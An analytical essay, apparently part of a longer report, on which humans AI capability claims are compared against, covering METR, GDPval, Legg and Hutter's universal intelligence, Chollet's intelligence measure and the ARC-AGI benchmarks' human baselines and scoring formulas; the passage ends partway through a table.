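When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, the number that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. It had measured human times for only five of those 31, compared with six of the original 14, and the other 26 times are estimates.

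Some human completion times are estimated instead of measured, mostly for practical reasons. A contractor may spend several days on one long task and still fail, and failed attempts don't count toward the average. As models improve, their time horizons therefore depend less on measured human times and more on estimates. The horizons are already very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, and since May 2026 METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

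### Experienced professionals as the comparison

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark measures whether professionals prefer a model's work to another professional's, rather than converting performance into time. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) chose 44 mainly digital occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. They recruited professionals who had at least four years in the occupation and a record of promotion and management, and who passed an interview, a background check and a quiz. These professionals had an average of 14 years of experience and based 1,320 tasks on their own work. The tasks took seven hours on average.

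For 220 of these tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared the human's work with the models' without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour. The best of the seven models tested, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human's work 47.6% of the time.

This figure counts ties in the model's favor, so it does not show that the model was almost level with the professionals. Two equally good contestants would each score more than 50% under this method. If they tied a tenth of the time, each would score 55%.

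The professionals' unusual experience also affects the result. Suppose their work would beat an ordinary worker's 70% of the time, a figure invented for illustration. Under the Elo formula used for chess ratings, the odds multiply. The model's odds against the experienced professional are 0.476 to 0.524, or about 0.91, and the professional's odds against the ordinary worker are 70 to 30, or about 2.33. The model's odds against the ordinary worker would then be about 2.12, or a 68% chance of winning. The same work could therefore fall short of one human standard and comfortably pass another.

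The choice of judges also matters. Human graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time. They may also have recognized some of the models, since OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes and Grok's output sometimes included its name.

GDPval also removes some of the advantages of experience. The instructions give the model all the context it needs, and the benchmark leaves out work that depends heavily on unwritten knowledge, private software or talking to other people. METR's maintainers had much the same advantages over its contractors. When Patwardhan and colleagues gave a model less context, it did worse. A high score therefore means a model can compete with experienced people on work that someone has already defined clearly, which is often only part of their job.

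The 2025 score is weak evidence about current models, and OpenAI's more recent announcements don't provide a newer score. OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, which left open whether the model met the economic part of OpenAI's own definition of AGI (EconoTimes, 2026). In November 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 6.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor on GDPval v2, an internal follow-up with longer assignments, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Without the scores themselves, the gain doesn't show whether either model performs better or worse than professionals.

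### People in different countries

METR and OpenAI at least chose people with relevant skills, but many comparisons refer only to "human" performance. *Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) compared language models with people from many cultures. On cognitive tasks, the models most resembled people from societies that psychologists call WEIRD, short for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic. The resemblance fell quickly for populations further from WEIRD societies. The correlation was −0.70, which means that this distance accounts for about half the variation in how closely the models resembled each population.

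Resembling people is different from being as capable as they are. Asked which two of a train, a bus and a track belong together, some people choose the train and the bus because both are vehicles, and others choose the train and the track because trains run on tracks. Neither answer is more intelligent, but a model that pairs the vehicles would look typically human only in a country where most people do the same. The correlation therefore doesn't show how much a human baseline for mathematics or programming would change from one country to another.

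It does show that people in one rich country can't be assumed to represent humanity. Burnell and colleagues' proposed sample of adults with a secondary education would have this problem if it came from only one country, however well it represented that country. Atari told IT Brief Australia that people working on AI should "be allergic to the term human" when they make such comparisons.

### Making "human-level" claims comparable

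Some of the necessary rules already exist in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of what AI models can do in chemistry and biology. Developers must state how many people took the test, their qualifications and how the evaluators recruited them. They must also describe the test conditions, including the resources people could use, and any differences between the human test and the AI test. They must justify summarizing the human scores with anything other than the mean or the statistic they used for the model. If they tested no people, they must explain why and provide another point of reference.

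Developers did not fully follow these rules in 2025. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three reports on leading models from that spring with the standard and found noticeable differences. The standard was published after those reports, so the differences reflect normal practice at the time rather than a refusal to comply.

METR's results suggest that evaluators should also state how well people knew the project before they started, because familiarity may have changed the time a small repair took by a factor of more than ten. They should report how they paid people and how many gave up, since a low human score may reflect a lack of effort. They should also mark which human results they measured and which they estimated, separately for short and long tasks.

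The most useful addition would be to publish each person's result, with identifying details removed, alongside the average. Readers could then choose their own comparison group, using the median if they care about the median worker or the top tenth if they care about the best specialists. The results would still describe only the kinds of people who took part.

A claim that follows these rules is longer and less exciting than "human-level at software repair". For Kwa and colleagues' four repairs, it might read: "Outside contractors who were new to the project scored an average of 0.75 out of 1 on small repairs and took 69 to 113 minutes. o1 scored an average of 0.43. The project's maintainers did the same repairs in 5 to 20 minutes."

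## Defining general intelligence by learning

METR's maintainers finished small repairs many times faster than the contractors because they already knew the code. Those times don't show which group would learn a new project faster. Definitions of AGI based on learning are meant to measure that ability to learn, and if they succeed, it may matter less which people a machine has to match. The proposals differ in how much they still rely on people. One makes no reference to humans, while Chollet's, the most detailed, deliberately keeps human tasks and human innate knowledge.

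### Reward in every possible environment

Shane Legg, who had suggested the term AGI, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter wanted a measure that would apply equally to people, dogs, flies and chatbots. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they condensed many informal definitions of intelligence into that of "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", then expressed each part mathematically.

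An agent is anything that chooses actions. After each action, the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. In one example, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and it earns a dollar for each correct guess. With fair coins, the best strategy is always to guess one. If the coins are biased, a good agent will notice and change its guess. Rewards let an agent learn the goal without having it explained in words, just as a trainer can teach a dog with food.

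The universal intelligence of an agent *π* is

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

The terms are:

- *μ* is an environment, and the sum covers every environment whose behavior a computer could simulate, including random behavior.
- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter allow only environments whose rewards add up to at most 1, however long the interaction lasts.
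- *K*(*μ*) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is preferable. For example, most people expect 10 after 2, 4, 6, 8. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four values of *k*, but 58 for the fifth. 58 would count as wrong on an intelligence test, although it is also consistent with the first four numbers.

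Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities made up for this example. The first rewards the agent for pressing the left button, the second rewards it for alternating between left and right, and the third is a game of chess. In the button environments, the available reward is 1/2 in the first round and halves each round after that. A simple learner gets one round wrong before it discovers the left button and two rounds wrong before it discovers alternation, but it can't play chess. A chess program always wins at chess and earns nothing in the other two environments.

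| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Learner's reward | Chess program's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press left | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Alternate | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Chess | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 0 | 1 |
| **Weighted total** | | | **0.070** | **0.001** |

The learner scores about 72 times as high as the chess program. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue below a basic learner that records which actions have earned rewards after each observation. An agent that also plans ahead ranks higher. In their example, an agent at the bottom of a slide can rest for a small reward or climb for none. If it climbs, it can then slide down and earn sixteen times what resting would have earned in that round. An agent that considers only the next reward will usually stay at the bottom.

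The toy case also shows how fast learners can score higher on the measure. Half of the reward is available in the first round, so each early mistake loses a large share of the total. A slow learner would lose much less in an environment that gave most of its reward later.

### What universal intelligence can't settle

Nobody can calculate an agent's universal intelligence, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity. If one could, a short program could use it to find and print the first string of symbols with a complexity above a million bits. But that short program would itself be a description of the string, far shorter than a million bits, so the string's complexity could not be above a million bits.

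Testers could approximate the score by sampling environments and using a measure of complexity that also counts running time. José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test, which people have taken, did something similar for letter sequences. The next letter in *a, d, g, j* (complexity 9) is *m*, and the next letter in *a, a, z, c, y, e, x* (complexity 12) is *g*. Legg and Hutter object that the test measures only prediction, since the test-taker's answers never change what happens next.

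Another problem is that a program's length depends on the computer that runs it, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. Switching machines changes every complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, because one machine can run a program that imitates the other. But each extra bit halves an environment's weight. If the reference machine had chess built in as a one-bit instruction, and the button environments took 6 and 8 bits, the agents' order would reverse, with the chess program scoring 0.5 and the learner about 0.009.

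Legg and Hutter admit that the order can depend on the machine and that nobody had found an elegant solution. They expect the effect to be small for highly capable agents if the reference machine is simple. That is plausible for a machine with no games built in, but someone still has to decide what counts as simple. Choosing a reference machine is therefore a little like choosing a human comparison group.

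The weighting is also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a reason for it. Even if an agent should prefer simple explanations, it doesn't follow that success in simple environments matters most. A program that described a kitchen or a law office would be enormously long, so doing well there would add almost nothing to an agent's score, even though most people would care far more about the kitchen than about the two buttons.

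The definition of universal intelligence is only partly about learning. An impossibly large table that listed a good action for every situation would get a high score without learning anything, and Legg and Hutter accept this because they care only about how well a system works. They also leave out how much computation a system uses. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems like a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller.

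The measure avoids comparing systems with humans, but it doesn't set a score at which a system becomes an AGI. Legg and Hutter suspect that people might not score very high compared with some machine learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialized for information from human senses. If so, using a typical person's score as the threshold could classify programs as AGIs that nobody would call generally intelligent.

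Goldfeder and colleagues call the definition infeasible because no finite system could do well in all computable environments. This would be a good objection if the definition required a score near the maximum, but it is much weaker against a scale on which any system can be scored.

### Working out what one doesn't know

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks AGI is more about being able to work out how to do unfamiliar things than about already knowing how to do many things.

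Defining general intelligence by learning excludes the giant table, which already contains every answer and never works anything out. It includes the bright six-year-old and the goat herder who would fail an academic test, because both regularly solve problems they have not met before. It also fits how employers judge new staff. A bookkeeper who doesn't know the company's software is still a good hire if she can learn it in a week.

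The definition is incomplete as a test, though. A six-year-old can work out how to open an unfamiliar gate but not how to file a tax return, and no adult can work out everything. Testers therefore have to decide which problems to set a machine, how long it may take and how much help it gets. If they require it to work out the things people can, they again have to decide which people. They also need to find out what the machine had not already learned, which is difficult if its developer keeps the training data secret.

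### Speed of adaptation

In February 2026, Goldfeder and colleagues proposed replacing the concept of AGI with superhuman adaptable intelligence, because they think even people are too specialized to be called general. A system has it if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They propose measuring it by how quickly a system acquires new skills.

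Some proponents of defining general intelligence by learning argue that a good definition must describe something possible, be consistent and allow people to measure progress. In their view, definitions based on performance make progress hard to measure because testers would need an ever-growing list of tasks. A definition based on learning has an obvious measure, which is how quickly a system adapts.

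Measuring how fast a system learns requires choosing tasks, because a system might learn a board game in an hour and never learn to cook. Goldfeder and colleagues exclude useless tasks but don't define "useful", though they mention economic value and social agreement as possible criteria. Learning speed also depends on the unit of measurement. A program that plays a million simulated games overnight learns quickly if speed is measured in hours, but very slowly if it is measured in games played.

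Half of Goldfeder and colleagues' definition also relies on a comparison with humans. It requires a system to exceed humans at any human task but doesn't specify which humans. Yet they object to benchmarks based on human performance, because the most capable systems need not resemble people and because programs that learn by playing against themselves can surpass people without imitating them.

The definition sets a more realistic standard by requiring adaptation instead of finished skills. A system doesn't have to master all human tasks at once, and it may specialize. The slogan for this view is that the AI that folds proteins should not be the one that folds laundry. A system could therefore meet the definition even if learning one job made it worse at another, which many people would see as a failure of general intelligence.

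### The scientist as a standard

In *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, Bennett (2025) compares definitions of intelligence and settles on defining it as adaptation, and AGI as an artificial scientist. Science is a good test of learning because scientists look for things nobody knows yet, so a machine can't have memorized the answers.

How strict this standard is depends on what "scientist" means. If the machine must do what a professional researcher does, the comparison group is a small, highly trained part of humanity. Evaluators would also have to decide whether to compare the machine with a doctoral student who applies a known method or with someone who founds a new field, and whether to give it a laboratory and colleagues, since few scientists work without them. In a looser sense, a scientist is anyone who makes guesses and tests them, including a toddler who keeps dropping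 a spoon to see what happens. Most people would meet that standard, but it would hardly distinguish a scientist from any other learner.

Bennett also distinguishes three ways to make systems more intelligent: increasing their resources, making them simpler in form, and placing weaker constraints on what they do. The difference between simplicity and weak constraints matters because Legg and Hutter rely heavily on simplicity. Suppose a robot has only encountered doors that open when pushed. "Always push" is a simple rule that fits all its experience. "Push, and if the door doesn't move, try something else" takes longer to state but constrains the robot less, so it works better on a door that has to be pulled.

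### Why Chollet separates skill from intelligence

François Chollet's definition is the most detailed attempt to measure learning while accounting for what a system already knew. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that skill is a product of intelligence and should not be mistaken for it. If an engineer studies a type of puzzle and writes a program to solve it, the program's success is evidence of the engineer's intelligence rather than its own.

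Developers can increase a program's skill by building in knowledge or by adding training data. Chollet describes a program that stores past situations with the right response to each and, in a new situation, uses the response to the most similar one. With unlimited data, it could play any video game well, but it would never handle situations far from those it had stored. Legg and Hutter would give such a program credit for every environment in which it succeeded, while Chollet would give it very little credit.

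His real example is OpenAI Five, a system that learned the team video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years of simulated play and beat top human players. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably. It could also play only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, whereas a strong human player can often play well with a new character on the first try.

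Skill is better evidence of intelligence in people than in machines, because people have to learn chess. This answers the complaint that critics move the goalposts whenever a machine succeeds. The critics may have reasonably inferred intelligence from chess skill in people, then discovered that the inference doesn't hold for machines.

Chollet therefore looks for generalization, which he divides into levels. A program that lists every position in tic-tac-toe doesn't generalize, because it never faces a position it hasn't listed. An image classifier that recognizes new photographs of cats generalizes locally. A robot that could make coffee in any kitchen would generalize broadly, across a category of tasks. People generalize to entirely new kinds of task that share only abstract features with tasks they have seen before. He also requires the situation to be new to the system's developers,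 since otherwise they may have solved the problem in advance.

### The terms of Chollet's formula

Chollet defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it turns its knowledge and experience into skill at a range of tasks, with more credit for tasks that demand more generalization. His formalism separates the learning system from the "skill program" it produces. For example, a training algorithm is the learning system, and the trained network that plays a game is the skill program. After training, the skill program is tested without the learning system.

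All the quantities depend on the solution, meaning the shortest program that does the task well enough. *H*(solution) is its length in bits, the same measure as Kolmogorov complexity. *H*(solution | *x*) is the length of the shortest program that produces the solution when *x* is already available. This length is small if *x* contains most of what is needed.

Priors are the share of the solution that the system already contains before training:

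*P* = (*H*(solution) − *H*(solution | initial system)) / *H*(solution)

Only relevant knowledge counts, so a card-playing system loses almost nothing for also knowing the capitals of Europe.

Experience, *E*, is the amount of relevant new information the system receives in training, divided by *H*(solution). Chollet sums this information over the steps of training, comparing how much of the solution is missing before and after the system sees each step's data. If a lesson contains 100 useful bits and the learner absorbs them at once, the lesson adds 100 bits to the learner's total and repeating it adds nothing. If the learner needs five repetitions before it retains anything, the total is 500 bits. The measure therefore penalizes slow learners without penalizing fast ones for repeated lessons.

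Generalization difficulty, *GD*, is the share of the solution still missing for someone who has both the initial system and the shortest program that would have been perfect in training:

*GD* = *H*(solution | shortest training solution, initial system) / *H*(solution)

If the shortest program that works in training also works in the test, the difficulty is zero. Chollet illustrates the opposite case with three points on a line. In training, a learner is given −0.75, labeled "false", and 0.15, labeled "true". The very short rule "true if the number is greater than zero" fits both, but it fails on the test point, −0.1, which is "true". A program that stores both examples and copies the label of the nearest one gets −0.1 right, but it is longer. A learner may therefore need to keep information that was of no use in training.

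Chollet's example is compatible with Legg and Hutter's use of Occam's razor, because they apply it to explanations of the environment, whereas his example concerns the shortest program for responding to it. A simple response can succeed in a complicated environment as long as nothing important changes, but an accurate explanation of the environment would still help when something does.

The complete formula for the intelligence of a system over a chosen scope of tasks is

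intelligence = average over tasks of [*ω* × *θ* × Σ Pr(*C*) × *GD* / (*P* + *E*)]

Here *θ* is the skill the task requires, *ω* is how much the evaluator values that skill, and Pr(*C*) is the probability of a course of training, *C*. The sum includes only courses after which the system reaches the required skill, so a system that often fails to learn gets a lower score.

### Two learners with the same skill

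Suppose two systems learn a new card game to the same standard, and the shortest adequate program for playing it is 1,000 bits long. Learner A starts with little relevant knowledge. Learner B's developers knew many card games and built much of that knowledge into it. All the figures are invented, and *ω* × *θ* is 1 for both learners.

| | Learner A | Learner B |
|---|---|---|
| Hands played | 60 | 40 |
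| Priors (*P*) | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Experience (*E*) | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Generalization difficulty (*GD*) | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Score, *GD* / (*P* + *E*) | 1.2 | 0.375 |

B learned the game in fewer hands, so it scores higher on speed of adaptation. A scores more than three times as high as B on Chollet's measure, because B had less left to learn. A test of speed alone can't show whether a learner adapted quickly because it learns well or because it had less to learn.

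Built-in knowledge lowers B's score in two ways. It raises the denominator from 0.5 to 0.8, which divides the score by 1.6. It also halves the generalization difficulty, because B's initial system already covers much of what the test requires. Chollet intends this, since he wants a system that can do the task from the start to score close to zero.

Reliability can reverse the result. If A reached the required standard in only a quarter of its training runs, and B always did, A's score would fall to 0.3, below B's. Which learner is more intelligent also depends on the other tasks in the scope, because the final score is an average over all of them. B might do much worse at a game its developers had never considered.

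### Measuring what a learner already knows

No one can fill in the table exactly for a real system, because the formula uses the same uncomputable measure of complexity as Legg and Hutter's. An evaluator who wanted only an approximation would still have to find a short solution to the task and then work out how much of it a network with billions of parameters already contains. Chollet admits that fully quantifying prior knowledge would generally be impractical and recommends comparing only systems with similar priors.

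The distinction between priors and experience is hard to apply to language models. Their pretraining could count as priors, because it happens before they encounter the task, or as experience, because they learned from data. The choice affects the result even though the formula adds the two together. Priors count only what a system has retained and can never exceed 1, while experience counts relevant information every time a slow learner fails to absorb it and has no such limit. Suppose a model has retained 500 relevant bits of a 1,000-bit solution after receiving 5,000 bits of relevant information, counting repeats. Its pretraining adds 0.5 to the denominator if it counts as priors and 5 if it counts as experience.

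The boundary between knowledge and intelligence is also unclear. Chollet separates innate knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist, from innate ways of learning, such as looking for causes. He wants evaluators to control for the knowledge but not for the ways of learning, because those are the intelligence they want to measure. He concedes that some abilities, such as navigation, could belong to either category. The formula for priors doesn't separate the two categories, since it includes anything in the initial system that shortens the solution.

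Chollet's practical answer is to control priors through the choice of questions. A test should rely only on the innate knowledge that Spelke proposed, and should avoid anything people have to learn, such as language, arrows and pictures of cats. ARC, the set of colored-grid puzzles he published with the definition, follows this plan. Knowing history gives a model no advantage on these puzzles, but its developers can still train it on thousands of similar ones. Chollet therefore says that systems with more extensive priors than the test assumes should not take the test.

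Chollet's definition can still be correct despite these difficulties, but a score on a learning test is evidence about intelligence in his sense only if the evaluator knows how developers prepared the system.

### Efficiency and the height of skill

A learner can be efficient without becoming very good. Suppose two systems with the same priors reach club level at chess after the same ten games. One never improves further, while the other later becomes world champion. The formula above gives them the same score because it doesn't count skill beyond the required level.

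Chollet has a second version that combines the highest skill a system can reach with its efficiency. A system with a maximum skill of 50 and an efficiency ratio of 0.8 scores 40, and so does one with a maximum of 100 and a ratio of 0.4. An employer hiring a tax adviser or a surgeon would care a great deal about the difference in maximum skill. Chollet partly avoids this problem by treating the maximum, which he calls the system's potential, as a separate property that evaluators should also ask about.

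People worried about dangerous systems also have reason to look beyond efficiency, because an inefficient learner that eventually exceeds every human expert could do more harm than an efficient one that stops at the level of a student. Chollet's definition of efficiency also covers only information. He says that evaluators could add computing power, time, energy or risk for particular purposes, but his basic formula would not penalize a system that used vast amounts of energy to learn chess from ten games.

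The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all we ordinarily mean by the word. This doubt is reasonable, because a mathematician who learns slowly and proves a great theorem at sixty seems highly intelligent, and a definition based only on her rate of learning would not explain why.

Chollet wants a definition that gives researchers a useful target, and he doesn't claim that his is the one true definition. Joseph Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, judges definitions in a similar way, using four criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap: similarity to the ordinary concept, exactness, fruitfulness for science, and simplicity. By these criteria, Chollet's formula is exact and has been fruitful enough to produce a benchmark, but it is far from simple and matches only part of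 what people mean by intelligence.

Chen prefers a definition based on predicting the future and benefiting from the predictions. His account of Carnap's work on probability suggests that "intelligence" may instead refer to two things, what a system can do and how well it learns. Carnap concluded that people were using "probability" for both the degree to which evidence supports a claim and how often something happens in the long run, and that no wider concept covered both. If the same is true of "intelligence", no single score for both will satisfy everyone.

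### Why Chollet keeps human tasks

Chollet chose human tasks rather than every computable task, which Legg and Hutter had included, although he agrees with Goldfeder and colleagues that people are specialized. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim and jump well, so it makes sense to talk about general fitness. Human bodies can also do things they did not evolve to do, such as climbing Everest, but they would fail almost everywhere else in the universe, including on the surface of Venus and in the space between stars.

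He thinks the mind is similar, and his examples are better evidence than the fact that computers beat people at chess. People are good at finding a short route through a small set of points on a page. When asked to find the longest route instead, they do worse than one of the simplest methods, always going to the farthest remaining point. They are also very good at fitting shapes together in two dimensions, much worse in three, and effectively unable to do it in four. There is no obvious reason to expect this pattern in a mind whose abilities were independent of human evolution.

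Goldfeder and colleagues say that Chollet contradicts himself when he calls human intelligence general "in a limited sense". There is no contradiction if generality comes in degrees.

One of Chollet's three main reasons for a human-centered scope is the no-free-lunch theorem, from which he concludes that a definition has to favor some problems. But this doesn't show that it must favor human problems. Legg and Hutter's measure, for example, gives more weight to simple environments, and they point out that the theorem therefore doesn't apply to it.

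His other reasons are stronger. He argues that the value of a scope is subjective, and that people would have no interest in a system whose abilities had nothing in common with theirs. They might not even recognize it as intelligent, just as they rarely call an octopus intelligent for its camouflage. He also argues that human tasks are the only scope researchers can currently approach and assess meaningfully. He therefore considers a human frame of reference necessary, although he accepts that very different kinds of intelligence could exist and have value.

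This last argument is practical and may not always hold. If people came to rely on machines for tasks that no human could do, they would have a reason to include those tasks and might also have ways to check the results. Goldfeder and colleagues want to include them now.

### Whether the comparison group comes back

Chollet's rules for a fair comparison involve two different groups of humans, although choosing human tasks doesn't by itself require choosing a group. The machine should be able to learn the same range of tasks as "a typical human", and the comparison should measure how efficiently it reaches the skill of "a human expert". A typical person could learn to play the violin, but few people will ever play like an expert, and some couldn't however much they practiced.

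A third choice is how efficiently the machine must learn. People learn at different speeds, and the same person may learn a language more easily at six than at sixty. A definition that requires a machine to learn as efficiently as "a human" therefore needs to specify a percentile, an age and a starting level, as an adult performance standard does. It also needs to specify how much teaching each learner gets.

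Evaluators could set an absolute limit instead of comparing the machine with a particular person. For example, they might require a machine to learn any ordinary office job to a competent standard within 200 hours of instruction, which would be the kind of budget Majumdar wants. People would still choose the jobs, the standard and the number of hours, and they would probably base the number on how long a new employee takes.

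Even so, a learning definition reduces some of the earlier problems. If the accountant and her twin, the goat herder, both had to learn an unfamiliar game that relied only on innate knowledge, schooling might still give the accountant some advantage, but the test wouldn't penalize the herder for never studying algebra. The choice of comparison group matters least for innate knowledge, because everyone has it if Spelke is right. It matters much more for the required skill level and learning rate, because people differ widely in both and no theory of intelligence determines the right values.

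## Measuring learning on first contact: the ARC-AGI tests

Chollet addressed the problem of prior knowledge by using puzzles that require no knowledge people have to be taught. Three tests now take this approach. Chollet published the first in 2019, and the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit he later started with Mike Knoop, released the other two. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation describes an AGI as a system that can learn anything people can learn, and "as efficiently as a human can". To score a machine's efficiency, the foundation first had to decide which human it meant.

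### Two tests made of colored grids

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1, the first of the three tests, shows the test-taker a few pairs of input and output grids. The grids have up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colors, and a single rule turns every input into its output. The rule might be to fill every closed outline with red. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input. Each puzzle is unique, so memorizing earlier answers doesn't help.

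Most of these puzzles take people about 30 seconds. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the original private set scored 97% and 98%, and between them they solved every puzzle. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the format but needs more steps of reasoning, and its puzzles take people about 300 seconds each. The foundation tried them on more than 400 untrained people, with two to ten attempting each puzzle, and every puzzle in the final set was solved by at least two people. A puzzle counts as solvable even if eight of the ten people who try it fail, so the claim that humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2 does not mean that a typical person would get full marks.

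Machines took years to make progress. The winner of a 2020 competition reached about 20% on ARC-AGI-1 by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024, the best competition entry reached 53.5% through test-time training, which adjusts a model's parameters on the test puzzle's own examples before it answers. OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering, also made large gains. Models that had only been pretrained still did poorly in March 2026.

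On ARC-AGI-2, the 2025 competition winner scored 24% at 20 cents per puzzle. Larger commercial systems did better by the end of that year. ARC Prize reported 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5, at $2.20 per puzzle, and 54% for a system Poetiq built on Gemini 3 Pro.

### What the models already knew

The foundation thinks that familiarity with the format explains part of these gains. Its evidence comes from a test in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think received the puzzles as arrays of digits. The prompt did not mention ARC or explain which digit stood for which color. The model's reasoning nevertheless matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta, as ARC does.

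This is good evidence that Google's training data included ARC material, but much weaker evidence that anyone trained the model to do well on the test. The public puzzles had been online for years, and a model could learn the color code from ordinary web pages.

The foundation also describes how a developer could deliberately prepare a model for the test. The developer has the model invent and solve new puzzles, checks the answers automatically, and trains the model on the reasoning that succeeded. Repeating this could produce millions of puzzles, and the private test questions would then be so similar to them that the model would hardly need to adapt. The foundation believes something like this happened with leading models, by accident or on purpose. The color code isn't enough evidence to tell whether it did, but training on generated puzzles is feasible. Nvidia's NVARC team, which won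 the 2025 competition, trained a small model on computer-generated puzzles.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the paired grids with simple video games, which the foundation calls environments. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in 16 colors. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. Nobody explains what the keys do, what the shapes represent or how to win, so the player has to find out by experimenting, then plan a way to the goal.

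The games avoid numbers, letters, pictures of real objects and conventions such as green for "go". They rely on ideas that the foundation treats as core knowledge: objects persist and collide, shapes can be inside one another, things fall and bounce, and some objects pursue goals. The first level of each game is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

Random play could beat a badly designed game, so the foundation ran automated players through each game for up to a million steps to check that they couldn't beat any level after the first. To keep the games different from one another, it treated two as too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. This is a practical version of the shortest-program idea in Chollet's formula, but it compares the games only with one another. It can't show how closely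 they resemble the material a company used for training.

There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private games for testing companies' models, and 55 fully private games for competitions. The private games are harder than the public ones and mostly use different mechanics, so practice on the public set should be of limited help.

In a 2025 preview competition, the winning entry used a small neural network to predict which actions would change the picture, and the runner-up built a map of the states it had visited. They scored 12.58% and 6.71% on three hidden games. Both explored as many possibilities as they could to find a winning sequence by chance. The foundation wanted to penalize this, so ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions taken as well as whether the game is solved.

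### The people behind the baseline

Ten members of the public tried each game at a test center in San Francisco. They played in 90-minute sessions, with a soft limit of 20 minutes per game, and received $115 to $140 plus $5 for each game they solved. The foundation accepted a game only if at least two of the ten finished every level on their first attempt. In total, 486 people tried 414 candidate games, and the three final sets contain 135 games.

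As in METR's tests, the pay may have affected how hard people tried. Some participants rushed through the games, abandoning hard ones to look for easier ones, and the foundation excluded their sessions. Excluding them makes sense for estimating what people can do when they try, but the results then don't describe everyone who came to the center.

The March paper contrasts people, who can solve 100% of the games, with leading models, which scored below 1%. The human figure means that at least two people finished each game, while the models' scores depend on how many levels they completed and how many actions they used. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders use the foundation's game records to estimate that the average human tester, scored in the same way as the models, got 48% on the public set. That was still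 far above any model's score in March, even allowing for the public games being easier.

### How the score works

The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE). For each level, it compares the number of actions a machine took, *a*, with a human baseline, *h*. In the March version, the score for a completed level was

level score = min(1, *h* / *a*)²

A machine that takes twice as many actions as the baseline therefore gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. An unfinished level scores zero. The foundation squares the ratio because it thinks half credit would be too generous for a player who needed twice as many actions.

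Later levels count for more. In a game with *n* levels, the score is

game score = (1 × *S*₁ + 2 × *S*₂ + … + *n* × *S*ₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + *n*)

where *S*₁ is the score for the first level, *S*₂ the score for the second, and so on. The overall result is the average across games. The paper explains the formula with five levels, although its design rules call for at least six.

Only actions that affect the game count, so a machine can reason for as long as it likes between moves without losing points. To limit costs, the foundation stops a machine once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. A machine that finished right at this limit would get only 4% for the level, so it loses few points there by being stopped. It loses more because it can't go on to the later levels, which carry more weight.

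In April, the foundation revised the paper and made the scoring more generous. The March baseline was the second-best human, the person who used the second-fewest actions. The April baseline was the "upper-median" human, who is near the middle of the group. The revision also raised the cap so that a machine could earn extra credit for beating the baseline. The text gives the maximum for a level as 115%, but the formula caps the ratio at 1.15 and then squares it, which gives about 132%.

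An invented example shows how much the baseline matters. A machine plays a five-level game and takes 10, 20, 20 and 40 actions on the first four levels, then fails the fifth. The table uses the April formula:

| Level | Weight | Machine's actions | Score if the baseline is 10 | Score if the baseline is 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/15 | 10 | 100% | 132.25% |
| 2 | 2/15 | 20 | 25% | 100% |
| 3 | 3/15 | 20 | 25% | 100% |
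| 4 | 4/15 | 40 | 6.25% | 25% |
| 5 | 5/15 | failed | 0% | 0% |
| **Whole game** | | | **16.7%** | **48.8%** |

The machine plays identically in both cases, but its score almost triples when the humans are half as efficient. Very little of the increase comes from extra credit. The second score would be 46.7% with the March cap and 47.7% with a cap of 115% after squaring.

### What changed between March and April

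The models' published scores changed much less predictably:

| Model | March version | April version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.25% | 0.50% |
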